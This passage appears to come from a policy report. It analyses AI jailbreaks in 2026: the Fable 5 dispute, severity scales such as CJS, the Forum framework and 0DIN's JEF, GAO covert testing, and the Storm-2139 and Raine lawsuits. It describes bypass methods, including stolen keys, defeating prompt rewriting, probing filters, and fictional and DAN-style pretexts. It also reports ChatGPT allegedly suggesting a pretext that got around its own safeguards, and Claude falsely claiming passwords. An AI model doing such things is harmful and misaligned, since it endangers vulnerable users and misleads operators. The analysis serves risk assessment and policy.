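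Anthropic said that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that these requests then go to Opus 4.8. It has not published how much more often. The company's own list of benign uses includes debugging and the repair of known flaws, so the fix diverts some of the work that Anthropic wants Fable 5 to do. Moussouris had predicted this when she wrote that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. She was right about the side effect, but wrong if she meant that nobody could block the technique.

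A more accurate check lets Anthropic narrow the margin again while guarding the same dangerous abilities. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company later adjusted the model's biology classifier so that it would stop fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, also passes fewer cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8 than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. For each request to Opus 5, a probe reads the model's internal activity, and a second model judges whatever the probe flags.

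### Is every jailbreak an emergency?

The administration had some reason for haste. On the evening of 11 June, officials had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards of a publicly available model with exceptional hacking abilities. They could not yet know how broadly the technique worked. If it was universal, a delay of several days might have given criminals time to find flaws in hospital or bank systems, whereas an unnecessary shutdown could be reversed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and fixed the problem or paused access.

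This argument justifies a short pause while experts find out what a jailbreak does, but not an 18-day one, unless the tests showed something worse than the public evidence does. The most useful test is to give the same code to a few weaker models and see whether they find the same flaws, which can be done quickly. If they do, the public already faced that risk before the jailbreak, and shutting down one model does little to reduce it.

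The mere existence of a bypass cannot be the trigger either. A provider with a wide safety margin blocks many harmless requests, so people will keep finding minor jailbreaks to get them answered. A provider with no margin would answer the same requests directly, so there would be no jailbreak to report. If governments punished every bypass, they would penalise the more cautious company. Fable 5 needed a bypass to do what, according to Moussouris, other models often do when asked.

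Options short of a worldwide shutdown deserve more attention than they got in June. A provider that confirms a jailbreak can send a wider range of requests to a weaker model for a few days, suspend the accounts that used the technique, or limit the stronger model to customers whose identity it has checked. Each of these interrupts fewer people, but requires the provider to act before it is certain that the report is serious, which Anthropic seems to have been reluctant to do.

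The two sides disagreed about how serious the failure was and who should decide, but neither treated the jailbreak as the user's responsibility. Nobody blamed Amazon's researchers for typing the prompts, or suggested that Anthropic could leave the problem to computer crime law. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. In June there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began to draft one after the suspension.

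The lack of a known threshold also affects whether people report jailbreaks. If a single report can get a product taken off the market, providers have a reason to keep outside researchers away from their models, and competitors have a reason to exaggerate their findings.

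## Scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is

When Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026 about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was, they had no common scale for rating it. Software companies have had one for ordinary vulnerabilities, called CVSS, for nearly two decades. A flaw in LangChain's calculator, for example, scored 9.8 out of 10. Two proposals in 2026 applied the idea to jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July, and the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November.

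Both proposals assume that people will keep finding jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article by a security specialist, cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Such a proof shows that some bypass exists, but not how hard it is to find. Providers still need to decide which reported bypasses to fix first.

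### Anthropic's draft scale

Under Anthropic's proposal, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

1. Capability gain is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information he already has, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. The highest score is 4, for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
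2. Breadth of capability gain is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

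Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise a jailbreak supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models an attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak might take a skilled prompter many attempts and still produce something that a professional hacker could not make himself. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick out the few good answers is supplying much of the expertise himself. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work, and errors like that would lower a jailbreak's score.

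The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

That intention makes it reasonable to add the scores. If each point stands for multiplying the danger by some factor k, a jailbreak with scores g, b, w and d on the four axes has a danger proportional to

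k^g × k^b × k^w × k^d = k^(g + b + w + d)

Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so the formula is for understanding the scale, not for calculating expected damage. It helps explain why zero capability gain needs its own rule. When g is 0, the first factor is 1 rather than 0, so a jailbreak that adds no capability could still get a high total by being broad, easy to use and public.

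Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it: an output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness will take a long time to fix; or a jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other known ones. The rule stops a company from lowering an awkward result after the calculation. It offers less protection at the first step, where the company can end the scoring by deciding that the capability gain is zero.

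A high rating would also affect how fast Anthropic responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed their severity. It is also creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

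The Forum's framework is very similar. It also has four axes, but each runs from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each axis.

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
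| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model with further instructions | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires a lot of computing, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

A jailbreak's severity score combines capability gain and scope, and its likelihood score combines ease of deployment and discovery. The Forum adds the two scores to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new therefore cannot get a high rating just because it is easy to find.

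The Forum still wants companies to deal with jailbreaks that score zero, through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. For instance, a jailbroken model might help someone knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Attackers can already buy this service on the black market, so the jailbreak would score zero for capability gain unless it produced a better attack than the ones on sale.

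The Forum's first axis defines a zero by comparing the jailbroken model with other tools, but defines a three by comparing it with the same model without its safeguards. A complete bypass of a weak model could meet both definitions, since it would unlock everything the model can do and still give an attacker nothing new. Such a jailbreak would presumably score zero, given how much weight the Forum puts on gain over existing tools. Anthropic's axis avoids this problem by comparing the best outputs with the work of human experts.

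Version 1.0 is a draft. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari reports that the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write the framework.

### Three examples

The table scores three examples on the Forum's four axes. The scores are illustrative, and neither Anthropic nor the Forum has published them. The last column is the sum of the four scores, before any special rule for capability gain.

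| Example | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon's finding, on Anthropic's facts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Amazon's finding, on the government's facts | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| DAN-style prompt that yields public hacking advice | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

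#### Log4Shell

Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging component that many Java programs use. Anthropic uses it to show how a jailbreak's score depends on the date. It first imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw in December 2021, and assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. It then imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today, and rates this one CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the flaw.

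The scores in the table assume a prompt that finds only this flaw and takes some skill to discover and use. In 2021, such a prompt would total only 5, which seems too low for one that exposes a flaw in so much of the world's software. Anthropic's discretion to raise a level would be useful here, because Anthropic gives a new critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that deserves a higher level, even if the technique is narrow.

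#### Amazon's finding

If Anthropic's account is accurate, Amazon's technique provides no capability gain, because weaker models could do the same. Its other scores are low or moderate because the researchers used it for one kind of work and needed several partly manual steps, although a programmer might easily think of asking a model to fix code.

The government has not published scores or the tests behind its decision. The closest thing to its account is David Sacks's claim that the technique unlocked Mythos's cyber capabilities. If he is right, the jailbreak fits the Forum's description of the maximum capability gain almost exactly. The scope score of 3 is a generous reading of Sacks, who compared the model to a cyberweapon but did not list which kinds of attack the technique allowed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in late June that the exact severity remained contested.

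A shared scale would have shown the two sides that they could agree on half of the scores and that most of their dispute was about capability gain, which they could have tested. It would not have settled the argument, because they disagreed about the facts needed to assign the scores.

Amazon's demonstration involved easy flaws. If companies score only the demonstration, a careful researcher who stops at a harmless example will get a lower rating than one who goes on to produce something dangerous. An assessor should therefore try a promising technique on harder tasks before giving it a zero, at least when the model is as capable as Fable 5.

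#### A DAN-style prompt

The third example is a public role-play prompt that gets a model to give hacking advice from ordinary tutorials. It works on many subjects, anyone can copy it, and beginners can use it, though they have to carry out the advice themselves. Its scores add up to 8, almost as high as the government's version of the Amazon finding and well above the discovery of Log4Shell in 2021. That ranking would be absurd, which is why a sum needs the zero-gain rule. Under Anthropic's scale, the prompt would be CJS-0.

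Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's examples include a database attack taken from common tutorials, rated CJS-0, and a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4. A DAN-style prompt could therefore be at either end of the scale, depending on what the model can do once it stops refusing. The same wording might produce a tutorial from one model and a working attack on an unknown flaw from another, so a rating has to name the model and the date as well as the technique.

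### Measuring against existing tools

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools separates dangers fairly well from nuisances, such as most bypasses of Fable 5's safety margin. It also makes sense for the baseline to change as tools improve. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* noted that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. A provider that blocked the discovery of Log4Shell now would protect almost nobody and would annoy people checking their own systems.

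The difficulty is that the existing tools include other companies' models. Suppose that a jailbroken model has capability C, that ordinary tools such as scanners have capability T, and that the best rival model will provide capability R. The capability gain is then

G = C − max(T, R)

or zero if the result is negative. If the rival's maker weakens its safeguards, R rises and G falls, even though nothing about the first model or its jailbreak has changed. The first company's jailbreak now looks less serious because another company has become less careful.

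When two equally capable models have the same weakness, each company can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model gives attackers nothing new, because they could use the other model. Yet if both companies fixed their models, attackers would lose everything between C and T. Scoring each jailbreak separately can therefore give both a zero even though the overall problem is serious. The Inception jailbreak worked on eight products, and each company affected could have made this argument.

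*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that finding a universal jailbreak that gets Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks cost as little as $24, and that someone could find the building blocks for some of the successful attacks with about 15 minutes of searching on Google. A jailbreak's severity rating can therefore depend heavily on whether assessors count help as already available when a rival model gives it only after being jailbroken. It would be hard to call that help unavailable if the jailbreak can be found for $24.

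The effect should be smaller for the most advanced capabilities. FAR.AI showed that people could get forbidden answers from Grok 4.5, but not that Grok could find the vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds. If only one model can do something, its rivals' weak safeguards do not reduce the capability gain from jailbreaking it. The problem is worse for ordinary malware and phishing, where many models are good enough and a criminal probably cares less about having the best one.

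A provider's own products can also lower the score. Anthropic named eight models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration from the Amazon report, and five of them were its own. It was right to include these five, since attackers could use them. But a company could make jailbreaks of its best model look less serious by selling a similar model with looser safeguards. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and reporting the result both with and without the company's own models would be a simple precaution.

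A jailbreak's rating also depends on which attackers the scale considers. Anthropic gives its highest scores for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts, because few tools can do that. A jailbreak that lets thousands of beginners do what any expert can already do may be just as harmful. Mitchell reports that the draft also considers reductions in the expertise, time or resources an attack requires, so helping beginners should raise a jailbreak's score. How much it raises the score will affect the rating of cases like the Mexican break-ins, which were apparently the work of one person.

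Capability gain is still the right measure for deciding whether to take a product offline in an emergency, but it is a poor measure of whether a company has protected its model properly. A fixed standard is better for that, because a company that fails it cannot excuse itself by pointing to a worse competitor. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published alongside its leaderboard. It defines attacks that any leading model should be able to withstand. FAR.AI calls the standard modest, and meeting it does not make a model secure.

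### 0DIN's scoring system

Mozilla's 0DIN programme uses a scale that has no measure of gain over existing tools. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models. RT is the share of forbidden subjects it works on. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. 0DIN gives the example of a jailbreak that scores 6.95. It affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gives answers that are 80% complete and correct.

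0DIN measures the answers with standard tests on subjects such as methamphetamine, nerve agents and anthrax. One test measures how closely an answer matches the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a March update that included genetic manipulation and brought the number of active scoring attributes to seven. 0DIN therefore covers many harms that the two cyber scales leave out.

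0DIN doesn't measure capability gain, so it can give a high score to a jailbreak that is not very dangerous. A jailbreak that worked on every vendor, model and subject and gave perfect answers would score 10 even if all of the answers were in a public library. 0DIN can also underrate a dangerous jailbreak. It normally counts up to five vendors and 31 models, so a perfect jailbreak of a single model could score no more than about 6.5, even if that model could do something no other tool could.

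0DIN's approach to weakly protected models is almost the opposite of the moving baseline. 0DIN requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model from a company other than xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because it found their models too willing to break content policies. It also gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on several vendors' models, whereas on the cyber scales each company could point to the others' models and claim little capability gain. This approach suits a business that sells protection to customers who use many different models, but it would be less useful to an official deciding whether one particular jailbreak was an emergency.

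### What the cyber scales leave out

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's framework rate only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Neither covers the biology jailbreaks for which Anthropic and OpenAI offer some of their largest bounties. Anthropic's cyber classifiers also don't cover fraud without malware, so a jailbreak that produces convincing scam letters would get no rating, even if many people lost money. Cyberattacks are probably a sensible place to start because an assessor can run an exploit on an isolated computer and compare it with what a scanner finds, while nobody can safely test instructions for a pathogen in the same way.

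The scales also leave out what a model can access once a business has deployed it, and Resilient Cyber thinks ratings will need to include this. A trick that gets a shop's AI assistant to approve false refunds may require no hacking skill and provide no capability gain, but it still costs the shop money. Deployers would have to assess these risks themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

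A jailbreak rating could be misused in the same way as CVSS if governments or customers treated it as a complete measure of risk. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, one study found that choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced federal patching rules based on CVSS with a decision method called SSVC. The newsletter criticized CVSS for not accounting for whether attackers were already exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system was exposed.

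There is also a conflict of interest. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony by the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, lists the Forum's six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which develop models that the framework could be used to judge. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer an independent organisation such as OWASP to maintain the scale. OWASP is already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which covers a wider range of weaknesses in AI systems. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits his bias. Other founding members come from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, as well as from NIST and CISA, so AIVSS would be only partly independent of the companies it rates.

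A good scale would be hard to write without the companies, because they know most about what their models can do without safeguards. Their helping to write it is less of a risk than a company also choosing the baseline, running the tests and announcing the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have complained that companies grade reports against unpublished criteria. A public scale partly addresses this, but outsiders also need to see the score on each axis and the list of tools used for comparison. A company could usually publish both without revealing the prompt.

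### Use by governments

No government appears to have adopted either scale. Anthropic wanted a common standard partly so that governments would know when to act. In June it offered to work with the US government on a voluntary one. The Forum's framework was not ready for official use while it was open for comment.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has judged jailbreaks without using a scale. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026, using two to plan an attack with an explosive device and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four at first responded with safeguards such as refusals or account suspensions, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The GAO, which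 published its report on 18 November, concluded that the plans were largely viable.

The explosives test would fall outside both cyber scales, although it concerns the kind of harm that worries the public most. The GAO's method also leaves the capability gain unclear, because its investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. When OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, the GAO referred to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. To measure the gain, the GAO would have needed a second group of investigators who tried to make the same plans without a chatbot.

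## Lawsuits over bypassed safeguards

In two American lawsuits, AI companies have blamed users. Microsoft sued a group that it says used stolen keys to enter its AI service and then got past its filters. OpenAI blamed the user in its defence after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his death. Neither court appears to have ruled on who was responsible, so most of what is known about the cases comes from each side's allegations.

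### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft rents OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure OpenAI service. In late July 2024, it found that someone was using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images. It sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The company calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the following February, names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

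Microsoft does not know how the group got all the keys it used, but the company's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says members collected exposed keys from public sources. The group wrote a program with a simple form for requesting pictures from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, so users did not need to know how to code. The program sent each request to a relay server, which passed it to Azure with a key stolen from a paying customer, so the request appeared to come from that customer.

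The keys gave users access to the service, but Azure's classifiers still checked requests and results for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. The service also rewrote risky prompts before generating an image. According to Microsoft, the group's program tried to prevent this rewriting. The program also told users when a filter had rejected their wording, which helped the group work out what would get through.

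Using other people's accounts probably made this trial and error safer for the group. Microsoft normally emails a customer about repeated abuse and may suspend the account, but here the warning would have gone to the business whose key the group had stolen. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

The complaint contains seven claims. The last column of the table covers a different case, in which a paying customer uses only his own account and gets past the filters through the wording of his prompts alone. The answers in that column are interpretations of the law, not court rulings.

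| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Would it work against the paying customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants entered restricted computers with stolen keys | Probably not |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), circumvention | They got past the key system and the content filters to reach copyrighted software | Possibly, for the filters |
| DMCA, trafficking | They supplied tools made mainly for getting past Microsoft's controls | Only if he distributed such a tool |
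| Lanham Act (trademarks) | They spread harmful images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source | Possibly, if he spread such images |
| Racketeering law (RICO) | They ran a joint enterprise based on fraud with stolen keys | No |
| Trespass to chattels | They used and burdened Microsoft's computers without permission | Doubtful |
| Tortious interference | They used up money that customers had paid for the service | No |

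### Why the stolen keys matter

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, depends on whether someone was allowed into a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the Act when he searched a database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. A customer who types a DAN prompt into his own account is in a similar position, because he is allowed to use the model but breaks a rule about what he may use it for. A provider might argue that a filter closes off part of the computer, but that would be much harder to prove than access with a stolen key.

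A case is much easier to make when it involves theft, as Microsoft's choice of defendants shows. The company sued three users who did not appear to have made anything that broke its terms. Their use of the service without permission was enough for the hacking claim.

The copyright claims come closest to treating a bypassed safeguard as a legal wrong in itself. The DMCA forbids getting around technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. Microsoft argues that its filtering software is a creative work and that the defendants, by defeating the filters, reached parts of its software otherwise closed to them. It seeks $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or $500,000 to $6.25 million, and the same amount again for trafficking in the tools.

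This argument is weaker for the filters than for the keys. Someone who gets a prompt past a filter receives a picture, but does not obviously gain access to any work whose copyright Microsoft owns. If a court accepted it, the argument might also apply to researchers who test filters without permission, adding to the legal risks they already face.

Microsoft quotes its terms of use at length but does not claim breach of contract, probably because the defendants used other people's accounts and it would have been hard to show that they had agreed to those terms. A provider suing its own customer over a prompt could easily show that the customer had agreed to its terms, but it would also have to prove its losses, which for a single forbidden answer may be close to nothing. Closing the account is cheaper and quicker than suing.

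The lawsuit's main practical result so far came early, when a judge let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft then saw members of the group blame one another online, and some wrote to its lawyers to inform on others. The company said it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. However, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, mentions no judgment or arrest in this one. Most of the named defendants live where damages from an American court would be hard to collect, so seizing the website may matter more than any award.

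The users are easy to blame here because they stole access and then worked to defeat the filters, but some of the companies involved could have made the theft harder. API keys are the default way to sign in to most Azure services, though Microsoft advises customers to use a stronger method for serious work and to check that they have not left keys in published code. The women in the images had no way to make the theft harder. The lawsuit includes no request on their behalf, although an order that stops the group would also protect other people from it.

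### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he told it about his anxiety and then about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August. Their *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

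In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the fullest version of the case, the family's lawyers argue that the danger came from OpenAI's own design decisions and that the company made the product less safe on purpose. According to the complaint, ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when OpenAI released it in 2022. In May 2024, OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The model still refused some requests for copyrighted material, which the family cites as proof that OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal.

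The complaint also says that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations, alerted his parents or required the model to direct him to human help. If this is accurate, one safeguard detected the danger and no other part of the service acted on it. CERT/CC had seen a less serious form of the same fault in its Time Bandit tests.

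The family says OpenAI changed the rules to keep people using ChatGPT. A non-commercial argument for the change is that a flat refusal can leave someone in distress feeling dismissed. But a provider can avoid a cold refusal without letting the conversation continue as before. The complaint cites a group of clinicians who recommended that ChatGPT immediately say it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, and direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line.

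#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in late November 2025. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it argued that, if the death could be attributed to any cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) lists the terms OpenAI relied on. They forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent or guardian's consent, and forbid anyone to bypass its protective measures or use it for suicide or self-harm.

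Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* reports that OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The company told the court the family had quoted his chats selectively. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check which side describes them more fairly.

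The two accounts are partly compatible, because ChatGPT could have suggested getting help 100 times and still given harmful replies in between. The plaintiffs acknowledge that OpenAI's instructions allowed the model to mention crisis services, but argue that this did little good while the model also had to keep the conversation going. The weight that the suggestions to get help deserve depends on the messages immediately before and after them, which are in the sealed transcripts.

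How much Adam had to bypass is also disputed. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that he had sometimes got past ChatGPT's safeguards with a fictional pretext, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea. That would be a jailbreak by most definitions, but a very slight one because ChatGPT suggested it. The family also says that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even the first time a subject came up. If so, a bypass explains only some of the replies.

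Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the answer "disturbing". In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), he objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

### Misuse and foreseeability

Under California product liability law, a company that relies on misuse as a complete defence has to show that the use was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. Showing that it forbade the use or did not intend it is not enough. For example, furniture makers know that people stand on chairs to change light bulbs. If a chair collapses under someone doing this, the maker cannot escape liability just by saying that the chair was meant for sitting on.

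Foreseeability is therefore the weakest part of OpenAI's misuse defence. Its terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, which suggests that it anticipated such use, and it had built a system to detect messages about self-harm. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards for people in crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). According to the complaint, the company has since acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Lu and colleagues saw a similar problem in smaller models.

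The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks in general. OpenAI already named DAN in its bounty rules in April 2023. A provider can hardly claim that it did not expect people to attempt jailbreaks, though it can still say that it did not foresee a particular wording.

Even if a use was foreseeable, the provider is liable only if the person suing shows that the product was defective or the company was careless, and that this contributed to the harm. The user's fault may reduce the award. If a jury values an injury at $100,000 and finds the user 30% responsible, the company pays $70,000. A court can therefore fault both the user for the jailbreak and the company for a badly designed safeguard.

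Foreseeability is also not a defense for the people Microsoft sued. Microsoft could foresee that someone would steal a key, just as a bank can foresee a robbery, but the robber is still liable. Foreseeability matters when an injured person claims that a company should have protected them and the company replies that it could not have expected what happened.

#### What makes a design defective

California has two tests for a defective design, and the family argues that ChatGPT fails both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The family says nobody would expect a chatbot to gain a child's trust and then encourage him to harm himself. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Courts applying this test consider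 whether a safer design was feasible, and the family points to the refusals that OpenAI had removed.

The consumer-expectations test would help a deliberate jailbreaker much less, because someone who spends an hour and a half getting a chatbot to drop its rules can't easily complain that he expected them to hold. The risk-benefit test is more promising, especially for anyone else he harms. If several providers already block a well-known technique at a reasonable cost, a court could treat their safeguards as evidence of a safer design. A lawyer might use evidence such as FAR.AI's comparison of four models. But the court would also have to consider how many honest requests the stricter safeguards block.

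A court can apply either test under strict liability only if it accepts that ChatGPT is a product. The family says it is, and because OpenAI filed a general denial, they have to prove it. A statute settles this question in the European Union, but American courts have been deciding it case by case. If ChatGPT counts only as a service, the family can still argue negligence, which requires proof that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

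OpenAI has also raised Section 230, an American law that generally protects online services from liability for content that others supply. Congress wrote it for services such as forums, where users write the posts. It fits ChatGPT less well because OpenAI's model generates the replies, although OpenAI can point out that the user's messages prompt them.

#### Warnings

A maker must also warn people about dangers it knows of or should know of. The family says OpenAI should have told parents that ChatGPT could make a teenager emotionally dependent and that its safeguards were limited. They argue a warning would have let them supervise Adam's use or prevent it.

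A ban in the terms of use is a poor substitute for a warning. Customers who read a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm learn what they may not do, but not that the safeguards may fail or that a child may be at risk. The people who most need the warning are also unlikely to find it there, since few parents read the terms of a service their child uses for homework. A company also cannot rely on people in crisis to obey the rule, which exists because they may turn to its product.

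### Rulings in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, no American court appeared to have decided whether breaking ChatGPT's terms defeats a claim like the Raines'. The closest ruling came on 13 April in a lawsuit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The estate says that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a separate suit against OpenAI by Adams's estate, in a California state court, was not a reason to dismiss the case. The state court has combined that suit with about a dozen others against OpenAI.

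The ruling is procedural, and the judge did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. One of his reasons, which bears on user responsibility, was that whether the model encouraged delusions and harm to others, and so caused Adams's death, is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged Soelberg to harm himself. A court could therefore find that Soelberg's own conduct weakens his estate's claim but not his mother's, because only he was talking to ChatGPT.

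OpenAI makes a different argument about foreseeability in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. This argument is stronger than the one about misuse in Raine, because a company may know that some of its users are dangerous without being able to tell which ones. Its strength here depends on what the gunman told ChatGPT and whether OpenAI's systems flagged it.

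### What terms of use can shift

Providers' terms forbid jailbreaking fairly directly. Under Microsoft's customer agreement, customers must not "work around any technical limitations" in a product. OpenAI's policies, as quoted by PC Gamer, "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm". Such terms let a provider close an account with little dispute and help it show that the user knew he was breaking a rule.

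Contract terms work best between companies. Microsoft makes its business customers responsible for any use by their users that breaks the agreement, and its code of conduct requires them to put strong technical limits on the model's inputs and outputs. If the furniture shop built its assistant on Azure without those limits, Microsoft could cite the contract in a dispute over who should pay. The shop may have lawyers who can read the agreement and engineers who can follow it, although it probably can't negotiate the wording.

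A consumer contract can shift much less liability. American courts generally don't let a manufacturer use standard terms to escape strict liability when its product injures someone. Breaking the terms can still count as evidence that the user was partly at fault, which is probably the most that OpenAI can expect from its terms if the Raines prove that the design was defective.

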